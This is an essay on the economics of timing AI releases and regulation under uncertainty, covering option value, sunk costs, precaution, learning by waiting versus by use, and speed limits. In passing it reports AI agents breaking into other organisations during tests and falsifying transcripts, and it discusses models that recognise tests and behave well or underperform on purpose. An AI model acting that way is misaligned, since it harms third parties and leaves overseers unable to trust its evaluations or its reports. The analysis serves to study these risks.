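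Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) restate his theorem in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. How much a small increase in the first-period choice, *x*, adds to the value of the future depends on what people will believe by then. Better information spreads out the beliefs they might end up with, since good news and bad news both become more convincing. If the benefit of extra *x* is a concave function of those beliefs (one that curves downward), the spread lowers its average and people should choose less *x*, whereas they should choose more if the function is convex.

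Epstein's savings example shows how this can go against caution. A person divides her wealth over three periods. Savings from the first period earn a fixed return, savings from the second earn an uncertain one, and she will learn something about the uncertain return before she chooses her second-period savings. Saving more in the first period keeps more options open. If she doesn't mind a lean period followed by a rich one, the prospect of learning makes her save more, so that she can invest more if the return turns out to be high. If she wants to consume about the same amount every period, the prospect of learning makes her save less, because she will be able to divide her money better later and so can spend more now.

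A similar conflict arises with pollution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that use a substance which may prove toxic as it accumulates. Both start with the same beliefs, but only one expects further research. That society has a reason to put off sacrifices until it knows how large they need to be, which the paper calls "learn then act". It also has a reason to cut back early, because its later response will depend on the findings and so it carries more risk into the future.

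The second reason outweighs the first only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their *risk aversion*. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike an uncertain result, and prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. If *v* is the function that turns consumption into wellbeing, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. When relative risk aversion (risk aversion multiplied by consumption) is constant, it must be below 1 to meet the condition. Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as "quite restrictive but plausible".

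Narain and colleagues think that such exceptions matter less than they seem to. The savings result is a reason against caution only if the person cares more about steady consumption than about total consumption, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up benefits over time. They also argue that more learning does not necessarily reduce caution when the condition set by Gollier and colleagues fails. Gollier and colleagues ask a partly different question, which is when every possible improvement in knowledge would lead people to use less now. A particular improvement can have that effect even when their condition fails.

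An AI company deciding how many people may use a hosted model is making a choice of degree, and the prospect of better monitoring next year could reasonably make it either bolder or more careful. Publishing a model's weights is much closer to an all-or-nothing choice, so the simpler result from 1974 applies.

### Rules also sink costs

Anyone who uses option value to argue for early regulation must also consider that regulation can be irreversible. A company that builds a laboratory to comply with a rule cannot get all its money back if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. Such unrecoverable, or *sunk*, costs give a government a reason to wait before regulating, just as they give a firm a reason to wait before building a factory.

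Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs a policy's sunk costs against its sunk benefits, meaning the irreversible damage it prevents. In his example, a policy that ends emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion. At the current damage of $20 a ton per year, it is worth $2.5 billion, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends it. But the damage is equally likely to turn out to be $10 or $30 a ton, everyone will know which in ten years, and the policy is only worth having if it is $30.

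If the government acts now, it pays $2 billion immediately. If it waits, it has only a 50% chance of having to pay, and it pays ten years later. At a discount rate of 4% a year, acting now therefore costs $1.330 billion more than waiting. But acting now also avoids $0.824 billion of damage from ten more years of pollution, and $0.419 billion of later damage that the government would choose to tolerate if the pollutant turned out to be mild. These benefits total $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million. Pindyck's variations on this calculation show that the answer is sensitive to how reversible the spending and the pollution are.

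| Version of the example | Extra cost of acting now | Extra benefit of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, with 2% of the pollutant disappearing each year | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| The government can cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Act now |
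| The damage will prove to be $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

In the last row, more uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, even though the worst case is worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the average damage stays the same, the value of waiting depends only on the regret the government avoids when damage turns out to be low. This is because with high damage, the government adopts the policy whether or not it waits.

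That reasoning assumes a late policy still works. Pollution builds up gradually, so a country that acts in year ten has suffered ten years of damage but can prevent the rest. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model in year one, a rule adopted in year ten cannot recall them. The bad case then counts heavily against waiting to regulate.

"Waiting" also means opposite things in the two examples, since in Pindyck's a government holds back a rule and in the release example a developer holds back a model. The two can be compared by looking at the cost of a rule that requires developers to hold models back for testing. On the figures used earlier, holding back one model is worth 2 more than releasing it. If the government and the companies have to spend 5 that they can't recover on setting up the tests, the rule isn't worth having for a single release, but it is for three similar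 ones, because holding all three back gains 6. If they could recover 4 of the 5 by selling the equipment and reassigning the staff, the rule would be worth having even for one release.

The case for acting early is strongest for rules that can be dropped with little lasting cost. In Pindyck's main example, acting now is better than waiting once the government can recover about three-quarters of the cost. A testing team that can move to other work would score well on this measure, and so might a rule with an expiry date. A rule that drives small developers out of business would score badly, because repealing it would not bring them back.

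Politics can make a rule harder to abandon than its costs alone would suggest. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, groups political inflexibility with sunk costs and says that in environmental policy their combined effect is often larger than that of irreversible damage. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports a related result by Charles Kolstad: if a policy has no sunk costs, faster learning about a permanent pollutant means lower initial emissions, but if some costs are sunk, faster learning could raise or lower them.

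The same paper gives a rough idea of how much these costs can matter. In its model, the damage from pollution fluctuates continually. With a discount rate of 4%, no upward trend in damage and fluctuations of 20% a year, the formula implies that the government should wait until the expected benefits of acting are twice the costs. Supporters of early AI rules can't dismiss this large margin simply by saying that some AI harms are irreversible. They have to show that the harm they fear is harder to undo than the rule, or much larger than the rule's costs.

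### Weak and strong precaution

Lawyers and diplomats usually discuss these questions under the *precautionary principle*, which has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration adopts a weak version, which only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this version sensible. Under it, a government may regulate before the proof is complete but does not have to regulate whenever someone can imagine a harm, and the measures must still be worth their cost.

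Stewart's *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty* describes strong versions as requiring regulators to ban or control any activity with an uncertain risk of significant harm. Sunstein (2003) sums up the attitude as "better safe than sorry".

Sunstein's main objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every course carries some risk. Suppose a government has to decide whether a developer may publish a model that is good at finding software flaws. The principle forbids publication, because criminals might use the model to attack hospitals. But it also forbids a ban, since hospitals might need the model to find the flaws before criminals do. Hugging Face relied on an open model after its own break-in, so the second risk is real.

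A defender of strong precaution could reply that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to change things, so the government could ban the model without proving that the ban is safe. But this rule makes sense only if leaving things alone is safer than changing them, which is disputed. If attackers already have comparable tools, the status quo is dangerous too.

Sunstein (2006) keeps a narrower principle for irreversible harm. When regulators do not know how likely or how large such a harm is, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* advises them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. Because an option has a price, regulators can use this principle to decide when further precaution is not worthwhile. In the release example, waiting costs the developer 10 and avoids an expected loss of 12, so the option is worth buying. If the model would have earned 15 in the first period, the option would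 be too expensive. Stewart's position is similar. He rejects the strong principle but wants regulators to consider the value of getting more information before they allow a risky activity, as well as society's aversion to large harms.

A separate principle covers catastrophes, whether or not option value applies. Sunstein (2006) defends it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, partly on the grounds that people sometimes underrate the expected cost of a catastrophic loss and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. He also relies on the distinction between *risk*, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, and *uncertainty*, where they can't.

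Some writers would not use expected values at all under uncertainty. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that governments should follow a *maximin* strategy for AI, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the release example, the worst outcome is 10 − 60 = −50 for publishing now and 0 for shelving the model. A maximin strategy therefore means shelving the model even when waiting yields no new information, although publishing now has the higher expected value.

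Maximin would give the same answer if the chance of harm were one in a billion. Tokson avoids this by applying maximin only to catastrophic risks that are "nontrivial". That restriction is reasonable, but someone still has to roughly estimate the probability. Maximin is also much less helpful if regulation could itself lead to catastrophe, for instance by leaving a country without the tools it needs to stop an attack. Regulating and not regulating then both have a terrible worst case, and Sunstein's objection applies again.

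### When the loss is extinction

After most disasters, survivors can study what went wrong and change the rules, but nobody could do that after human extinction. People have to learn how to avoid it from tests, theory and smaller accidents. Extinction would also destroy every other option that people had kept open.

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, gives two reasons to care about irreversible losses. People want to stay flexible when the future is uncertain, and some losses are unique. Both reasons apply to extinction, and the second becomes more important as the loss grows. If the loss in the release example is *L* instead of 60, and waiting reveals the truth, then waiting is better than publishing whenever *p* × *L* is greater than 10. With a loss of 10,000, waiting is better if the probability is above one in 1,000. With a loss of 1 million, the threshold falls to one in 100,000.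 Nobody can estimate the danger of a new AI model that precisely, so when the loss is very large, the calculation may depend mainly on a probability that is close to a guess.

If the loss is large enough, the developer should also hold the model back even if it would learn nothing by waiting. At the original probability of 0.2, publishing has a negative expected value once the loss exceeds 90. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then justifies waiting without any appeal to option value. But if the developer learns nothing, it will have no reason to end the delay.

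Only an extremely good test would remove the reason to wait. If a model has a 0.2 prior probability of being harmful, and a harmful model would cause a loss of 10,000, a test would have to catch more than 99.6% of harmful models to justify publishing one that passes. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who takes extinction seriously may not be persuaded by a test result that would satisfy a regulator of ordinary products.

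The estimated loss from extinction depends partly on how much weight the distant future gets. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calculates that $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at a 2% discount rate, but only $2 at 4%. Most of what extinction would destroy lies more than a century away, so a high discount rate removes nearly all of it from the calculation.

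Some economic models give extinction surprisingly little weight. Pindyck describes one by Narain and Fisher in which a catastrophe can arrive at any time and permanently reduce wellbeing to zero. This risk only raises the effective discount rate, so a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds one percentage point to the rate. People value future benefits less because they may not be there to enjoy them, and the model counts extinction only as the loss of those discounted benefits. Anyone who thinks future people's lives matter as much as those of people alive today will put the loss far higher.

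Releasing a model and regulating it are also less symmetrical if extinction is possible. If a rule turns out to be a mistake, people will be alive to repeal it, even if they can't recover the money or years they lost. That favours precaution as long as holding AI back doesn't create a comparable danger, for example by delaying a defence against another catastrophe. If it does, both choices could be irreversible in the same way, and a government would have to compare the two probabilities. Pindyck finds a similar difficulty with climate tipping points whose location is unknown. He agrees that they seem to call for earlier and stronger action, but asks how much stronger, and whether countries should cut emissions to 1930 levels.

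## Whether dangers are learned by waiting or by use

Holding back a risky technology helps only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Economists who study AI disagree about whether they would. Some assume *learning by waiting*, in which people discover a technology's dangers over time without using it more widely. Others assume *learning by doing*, in which people discover the dangers only by building the technology or using it at larger scale. Because of this disagreement, two economists can give opposite advice even when they agree on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it.

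Three economic models show how much depends on whether dangers are learned by waiting or by use. The original papers use the same letters for different things, so here *µ* is the probability that the technology is harmful, *d* is the damage it does if it is harmful, and *x* is the share of the economy (or of possible users) that has adopted it.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at rate *λ* per year. The new technology then starts to do damage in the sectors that use it, and each of these sectors has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back.

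As long as no disaster has happened, people's belief that one is coming changes according to this equation:

rate of change of *µ* = −*λµ*(1 − *µ*)

Each year without observed harm is mild evidence that a technology is safe, because a harmful one might have caused harm by then. The evidence is stronger when *λ* is high, because a harmful technology would then be more likely to have done so. The factor *µ*(1 − *µ*) is largest when *µ* is one half and close to zero when people are nearly certain, so they learn fastest when they are most unsure.

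In the main numerical example, *µ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Four years without a disaster reduce *µ* to 17%, and 20 such years reduce it to about 8%.

The equation does not contain *x*, so a society that has not adopted the technology learns at the same rate as one that has adopted it everywhere, and is in much less danger while it learns.

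The next step is to decide which sectors should adopt. Let *N* and *O* be a sector's yearly output with the new and old technology, *g* and *h* the rates at which those outputs grow, and *ρ* the rate at which people discount the future. Damage *d* is a multiple of *N*. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a planner who cares about expected output should adopt it in a sector when

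*N* − *O* > *µλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *h*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*)]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. On the right, *µλ* is the chance per year that a disaster arrives, and multiplying by *η* gives the chance that it arrives and traps the sector. The brackets contain the losses from being trapped. The sector loses the old technology's output and suffers damage that exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by *ρ* − *h* or *ρ* − *g* converts a growing yearly loss into a single value today.

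In the example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, the new one grows at 2.6%, the discount rate is 4% and *η* is one half. By year 30, the new technology produces about 20% more than the old. The chance that a disaster arrives that year and traps a given sector is about 0.13%. If *d* is 2, a trapped sector would lose about 136 times the old technology's yearly output, so the expected loss is about 18% of a year's output. That is less than the 20% gain, so the sector should adopt the new technology. If *d* is 3, the expected loss is about 29%, which exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait.

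Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in this way. As *µ* falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, the rule allows adoption in more sectors, from least to most dangerous. The table assumes that *d* is spread evenly between 1 and 5, and uses the formula for adoption over time from the working paper by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023).

| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Best share of sectors using the technology if it grows 2.6% a year | Best share if it grows 3.8% a year |
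|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts slightly earlier, because it becomes clearly better than the old one sooner. But it then spreads more slowly, and full adoption takes almost 60 years, compared with a little over 40 for the slower-growing one.

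A better technology can justify a longer wait because the damage it does grows along with its capability. If a sector cannot stop using the technology, a net loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 when the technology grows at 2.6%, and 500 when it grows at 3.8%. Waiting another year still forgoes only that year's gain, and most of a fast-growing technology's benefits come later anyway, so the planner gives up relatively little and avoids a much bigger loss.

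The result depends on damage being larger than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when damage is smaller than output (*d* below 1), faster growth calls for more adoption, although the planner should still adopt gradually. So someone who expects AI to cause only moderate harm can accept the argument and still want fast-improving systems adopted sooner. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it will be large makes the best delay longer.

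Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax on using the technology, set separately for each sector, could correct both problems, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector. A uniform tax could delay adoption but not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to choose.

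A ban of that kind makes sense only if people will know more about the dangers by the date it ends. The two economists defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also concede that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk, and they leave both possibilities to later work.

### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, people discover a technology's harms only by adopting it, and waiting alone reveals nothing. If the technology is harmful and a share *x* of the economy uses it in the first period, the probability that anyone notices the harm before the second is also *x*.

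As an illustration, suppose that full adoption brings a benefit *b* of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology does damage of 4, and that *µ* is 0.2. Suppose also that people value the second period at nine-tenths of the first, so the discount factor *β* is 0.9. On average, using the technology is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period, so a planner who could learn nothing would adopt it fully.

If people can reverse adoption, the planner's total expected payoff is

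*x*(*b* − *µd*) + *β*[*b* − *µd* + *µx*(*d* − *b*)] = 0.18 + 0.74*x*

Each extra unit of *x* adds 0.2 in the first period. It also adds 0.54 in the second, because it makes the planner more likely to discover a harmful technology and stop using it. The best choice is full adoption, which is worth 0.92. Without the information, full adoption would be worth 0.38.

If people cannot reverse adoption, a planner who discovers harm can stop further growth but is stuck with the share *x* that has already switched. This subtracts *βµx*²(*d* − *b*), and the payoff becomes

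0.18 + 0.74*x* − 0.54*x*²

The best *x* is now 0.74/1.08, or about 0.69, which gives a payoff of 0.43. Adopting fully would give 0.38, exactly the payoff with no learning at all. The planner would learn the truth for certain but would have no way to act on it. (A formula printed in Gans's draft would put the best *x* at 0.94, but it does not follow from the draft's own payoff function.)

A pessimistic planner may also adopt the technology in order to learn from using it. With these benefits and damages, a planner who learned nothing would refuse the technology once *µ* passed 25%. If use is informative and reversible, the planner should adopt fully until *µ* reaches about 39%, because what is learned justifies a loss in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, the limit is only about 29%, and the planner should try the technology on less than half of the economy.

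Gans contrasts this with what he calls "lab learning", in which people have a fixed chance of finding a harm even if no one adopts the technology. He treats the two separately, but one example can include both. Let *s* be the probability that tests show that a harmful technology is harmful before the second period, independently of what use reveals. The best level of adoption in the first period is then as follows.

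| Chance that tests catch a harmful technology (*s*) | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 58% |
| 50% | 100% | 37% |
| 75% | 100% | 0% |

If adoption is reversible, tests don't change the first-period choice, because using the technology is worthwhile on average and the planner can always stop. If adoption is irreversible, better tests reduce the need to learn from public use. Once tests catch a little over two-thirds of harmful technologies, the planner should adopt nothing until the results are in.

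The column on the right also implies, uncomfortably, that when tests are poor the planner should expose more people to the technology, since nobody will otherwise find out whether it is dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). He said that some long-term risks are hard to imagine precisely and that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". That follows from Gans's assumptions if OpenAI can withdraw the product and the first harm is small enough to learn from. Both conditions need checking for each kind of harm.

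In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), Gans accepts that some of AI's consequences will probably be difficult to reverse. He does not recommend releasing everything, but he prefers small-scale experiments to a pause because experiments let people find harms early enough to limit the damage.

### A speed limit that responds to both

A regulator who doesn't know which of these models is right could look for a rule that works reasonably well under either. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let people learn both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In each period a firm chooses how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. What people learn from one source can change how they interpret the other, for example when a side effect appears only after some years at a given scale.

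The regulator has two disadvantages. The firm may know more about the danger, in ways the regulator cannot specify. The firm also has different incentives, because it gets a larger share of the gains than society does or suffers less of the harm.

The proposed rule is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays under the cap. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows now. It raises the cap when the news is good and leaves it unchanged when the news is bad.

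In the two-period example with tests that catch half of harmful technologies, the first cap on adoption would be 37%. If neither tests nor use revealed any harm, the second cap would be 100%. If either did, the cap would stay at 37%, since people could not reverse earlier adoption. A firm that bore half of the damage would want to reach 100% adoption immediately, so the first cap would restrain it.

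Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst case than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing beyond what the regulator knows, no rule can do better than letting the regulator steer the technology directly, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit always achieves at least as much.

If the firm goes up to the cap, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below the cap, it must either have private bad news or want to keep its scale low in case bad news arrives later. Because the firm is less cautious than society, a danger serious enough to slow it down is also a good reason for society to want it slower. In the example, a firm that privately learned its technology was harmful would face damage of 2 against a benefit of 1, so it would stop without being told to.

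A regulator may wish it had committed to a different rule once it learns something new or the firm it regulates grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. For technologies with a finite number of possible levels, they prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best worst case for every kind of firm and way of learning they consider.

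Any other rule with the same guarantee as a plain cap must impose the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net charge, so it can differ only in the payments it attaches to levels below the cap. For instance, a regulator might collect a deposit and refund it when the firm reaches the cap. But a firm that discovered a danger halfway would lose its deposit by stopping, and might carry on to get it back. The regulator would want to scrap the deposit at that point, and the firm could anticipate this. A plain cap avoids this problem because it involves no such payments.

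This makes a cap attractive for a government that expects to be surprised. But the guarantee depends on what the regulator knows. A regulator that starts with a value of *µ* that is much too low will set the cap too high. The firm knows more, but this will help only if the firm has enough at stake to act on what it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how anyone would enforce them.

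Scale could mean the number of users or the capability of the AI system. Capping users works for hosted access, since a developer can admit 10,000 customers one month and 100,000 the next. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, it can no longer limit how many people use the model, so a cap on users could allow publication only when the regulator was willing to permit full adoption. A cap on capability is more flexible, since it could allow developers to publish weaker models while keeping stronger ones hosted.

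### What tests reveal before release

To apply any of these models to AI, a government needs some idea of how much it can learn without the technology being widely used. Gans says that lab results carry over when the process being studied works the same way outside the lab. This is why pre-release checks work for drugs and building materials. It also holds for some AI capabilities. An AI model that can break into a copy of a company's software in a closed environment can probably break into the original.

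A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the ability exists, but a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety, because the testers may not have used the right prompts, given the model the right tools or run enough copies. For instance, testing a single agent would not have shown how much further OpenAI's agents got by working together when they attacked Hugging Face.

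That attack also undermines the assumption that learning in the lab is safe. In Gans's version of lab learning, testing exposes nobody to harm, and Acemoglu and Lensman's society can learn just as safely if it hasn't adopted the technology. But OpenAI's agents were in a pre-release test when they broke into another company, and so were the Anthropic models that breached three organisations between April and July. Testing agents that can act on the internet can be a form of use. Delaying the release of such a system protects its users, but it protects outsiders only if the test environment is sealed.

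The companies learned from these incidents, and the harm was far from catastrophic. OpenAI found out what large groups of its agents could do before it offered the models to the public, which is roughly what a defender of pre-release testing would hope for. But the incidents also involved breaking into other people's servers, which the companies would have preferred to avoid.

### Models that recognise tests

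A drug has the same effect in a trial as in ordinary use, apart from differences between patients, but an AI model may be able to detect when it is being tested. If it behaves differently when it does, testers may not learn how it acts for customers.

Anthropic's breaches provide some direct evidence that a model's belief about whether it is in a test can influence what it does. The unreleased research model stopped once it decided that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 carried on, in some runs because it mistook a real company for part of the exercise.

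Opus 4.7's mistake made its behaviour worse than it might otherwise have been. A developer can discover that kind of mistake because it leaves a record of bad behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is harder to discover, because its test results would look just like those of a safe model. Nobody can infer how common this is from three incidents in 141,006 test runs.

Passing a test would be much weaker evidence of safety if harmful models recognised tests even a moderate amount of the time. Suppose again that *µ*, the probability that a model is harmful before testing, is 20%, and that a test catches 90% of harmful models when they don't recognise it. If they never recognise it, a model that passes has a 2.4% probability of being harmful. If they recognise it half of the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and that probability rises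 to about 12%.

| Share of harmful models that recognise the test and behave well | Share of harmful models caught | Probability that a model which passes is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 45% | 12% |
| 80% | 18% | 17% |

Repeating the test may not help. If the failures are independent, a second test catches some of the harmful models that the first missed. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next if the same company designed both. If half of harmful models recognise every test the developer can devise, the probability that a model is harmful will never fall below 11%, however many tests it passes.

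In Acemoglu and Lensman's equation, waiting keeps lowering *µ* towards zero as long as no disaster occurs, because each year without one adds new evidence. Another year of testing an AI model adds much less if the results all share the same blind spot. To learn more, developers would need a different kind of evidence, such as evidence from tests that the model finds hard to distinguish from ordinary work, or from methods for examining what happens inside the model as it produces an answer.

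Test records can also be misleading. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some of their transcripts, so a developer cannot assume that an agent's own account of its work is complete.

### What people learn only from use

Even a perfect test of an AI model would miss harms that come from how people react to it. In Gans's example from education, researchers in a lab could find that a chatbot makes it harder to assess students and so discourages them from working. They could not easily find out whether students would eventually, after some years, gain more from personal tutoring than they had lost. A new social media algorithm could likewise seem harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once most people were using it.

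Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's research, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers among the harms that are difficult to judge in advance. A trial with 1,000 employees can show that they finish their work faster, but not what happens to wages when every employer has the same software.

Society learned about the harms of some older technologies after they were in use. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives two examples, both invented by the chemist Thomas Midgley. Freon, used in refrigerators, released gases that damaged the ozone layer, and his anti-knock petrol polluted the air with lead. In both cases governments could still change course, and they eventually moved people to substitutes, although these were more expensive at the time.

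The last few years of AI also offer some support for learning by doing. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo share many of the letter's concerns but think in hindsight that the call was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a lot about benefits and dangers. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Their judgement also covers only the systems that existed then, and the capabilities that worry people most may appear only in later ones.

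A developer can learn from use before releasing an AI system widely. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study *beta testing*, in which the developer first releases the system to a limited group. In their model, the chance that the group's experience produces useful information is (*x*/*k*)^*a*, where *x* is the group's share of the population and *k* is the share needed to be certain of getting that information. When *a* is lower, a small group is more likely to produce it.

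Setting *k* to the whole population and *a* to 1 gives Gans's assumption. Releasing a system to 1% of people then has a 1% chance of revealing anything. The chance rises to 10% if *a* is 0.5, and to 63% if *a* is 0.1. So the disagreement over whether dangers are learned by waiting or by use is partly about how much a small group of users can reveal. The value of *a* is probably low for software faults, which appear quickly and affect everyone in similar ways, and probably close to 1 for changes in wages or schools.

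Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of beta testing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about its risks before releasing it more widely. Under the policy they recommend, a regulator would decide whether a system needs a beta test, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. They also allow for harms that differ between the short and the long run, so some uncertainty remains even after a successful test reduces it.

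A trial can go perfectly and still teach the developer almost nothing about deliberate misuse, because developers choose partners they trust, and those partners are the people least likely to attack a hospital. Suppose one person in a million would use a system to make a biological weapon. A random sample of 10,000 people would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person, and vetting would reduce that chance further. A public release to 500 million people would include about 500 of them.

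### Harms that give no small warning

Learning from use works best when the first harm is small. For example, a user complains about bad advice from a chatbot, and the developer fixes the chatbot before many others get the same advice. Cyberattacks often provide warnings like this too. The victims of the 2026 break-ins lost data and had to rebuild machines, but others learned from their experience.

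Other harms may not start small. An engineered pathogen might cause no incidents for years and then kill many people the first time someone used it. In Gans's model, limited adoption means limited damage, so a planner can learn about the danger without risking much harm. With a pathogen, limited adoption makes an attack less likely but not smaller, and the first clear evidence that adoption had gone too far would be the outbreak.

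This alone does not refute the case for learning by doing. If a planner cares only about averages, a 10% chance of losing 4 is no worse than a certain loss of 0.4, and a society that survived the first outbreak could prevent the second. The case for learning by doing fails when there would be no second period. In the example, the information from full use was worth 0.54, all of it from avoiding later harm. A harm that ends in extinction has no such benefit, because nobody is left to use what it revealed.

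A clean record is also less reassuring about rare disasters than about frequent faults. If a harmful chatbot would give dangerous advice every day, a month without complaints is good evidence that it is safe. If a harmful system would lead to a disaster only once in 20 years on average, a year without one reduces *µ* from 20% to just over 19%. By the time people have a year's experience with a frontier model, developers have usually released a more capable one, and that experience may not apply to it.

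For this kind of harm, people have to rely on tests and earlier warning signs. A developer can check whether a model gives accurate instructions for one difficult step in making a pathogen, without anyone making it. Such a test measures an ability that the harm requires, but someone still has to judge how much that ability would help a real attacker. The test can also understate the ability if the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly.

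A speed limit could account for these differences by capping each ability separately. A government could let hosted chatbots spread quickly through offices and schools, where harm should appear gradually and a developer can change the service. It could base the cap on help with dangerous biology on test results, and not raise it merely because ordinary use had gone well. A developer that hosts its model can follow both limits by blocking most biological requests while serving everyone else. If it published the weights, any dangerous biological knowledge in them would spread as fast as the rest of the model, since people who download it can remove the refusals.

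## What delay costs and how long a pause should last

In the examples so far, a developer that held back a model lost money. Delay can also lead to deaths. If an AI system would have found a cure for a cancer, the people who die of that cancer while governments hold the system back suffer an irreversible harm too. Anyone who argues from irreversibility has to count those deaths as well as the ones a release might cause.

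In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) builds a series of models around this objection. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and *superintelligence*, which would do it far better. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, where other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient has a small, growing chance of dying each day. Waiting for a better surgeon can make sense, though usually not for long.

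### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live and that, if the launch goes safely, rejuvenation medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. The limit is this high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

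Most people who favour delay want to wait until a launch is safer, so in Bostrom's next model safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. Another year of research lowers it by about 2 percentage points, which is worth 28 years of life to the average person (0.02 × 1,400). But about one person in 40 dies during that year and loses an 80% chance of another 1,400 years, which is also a loss of 28 years when averaged over everyone. Because the gain and the loss nearly cancel out, the best choice in the model is to wait only eight months and launch at a risk of almost 19%.

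The waiting times below are Bostrom's, and the risks at launch follow from his assumptions.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

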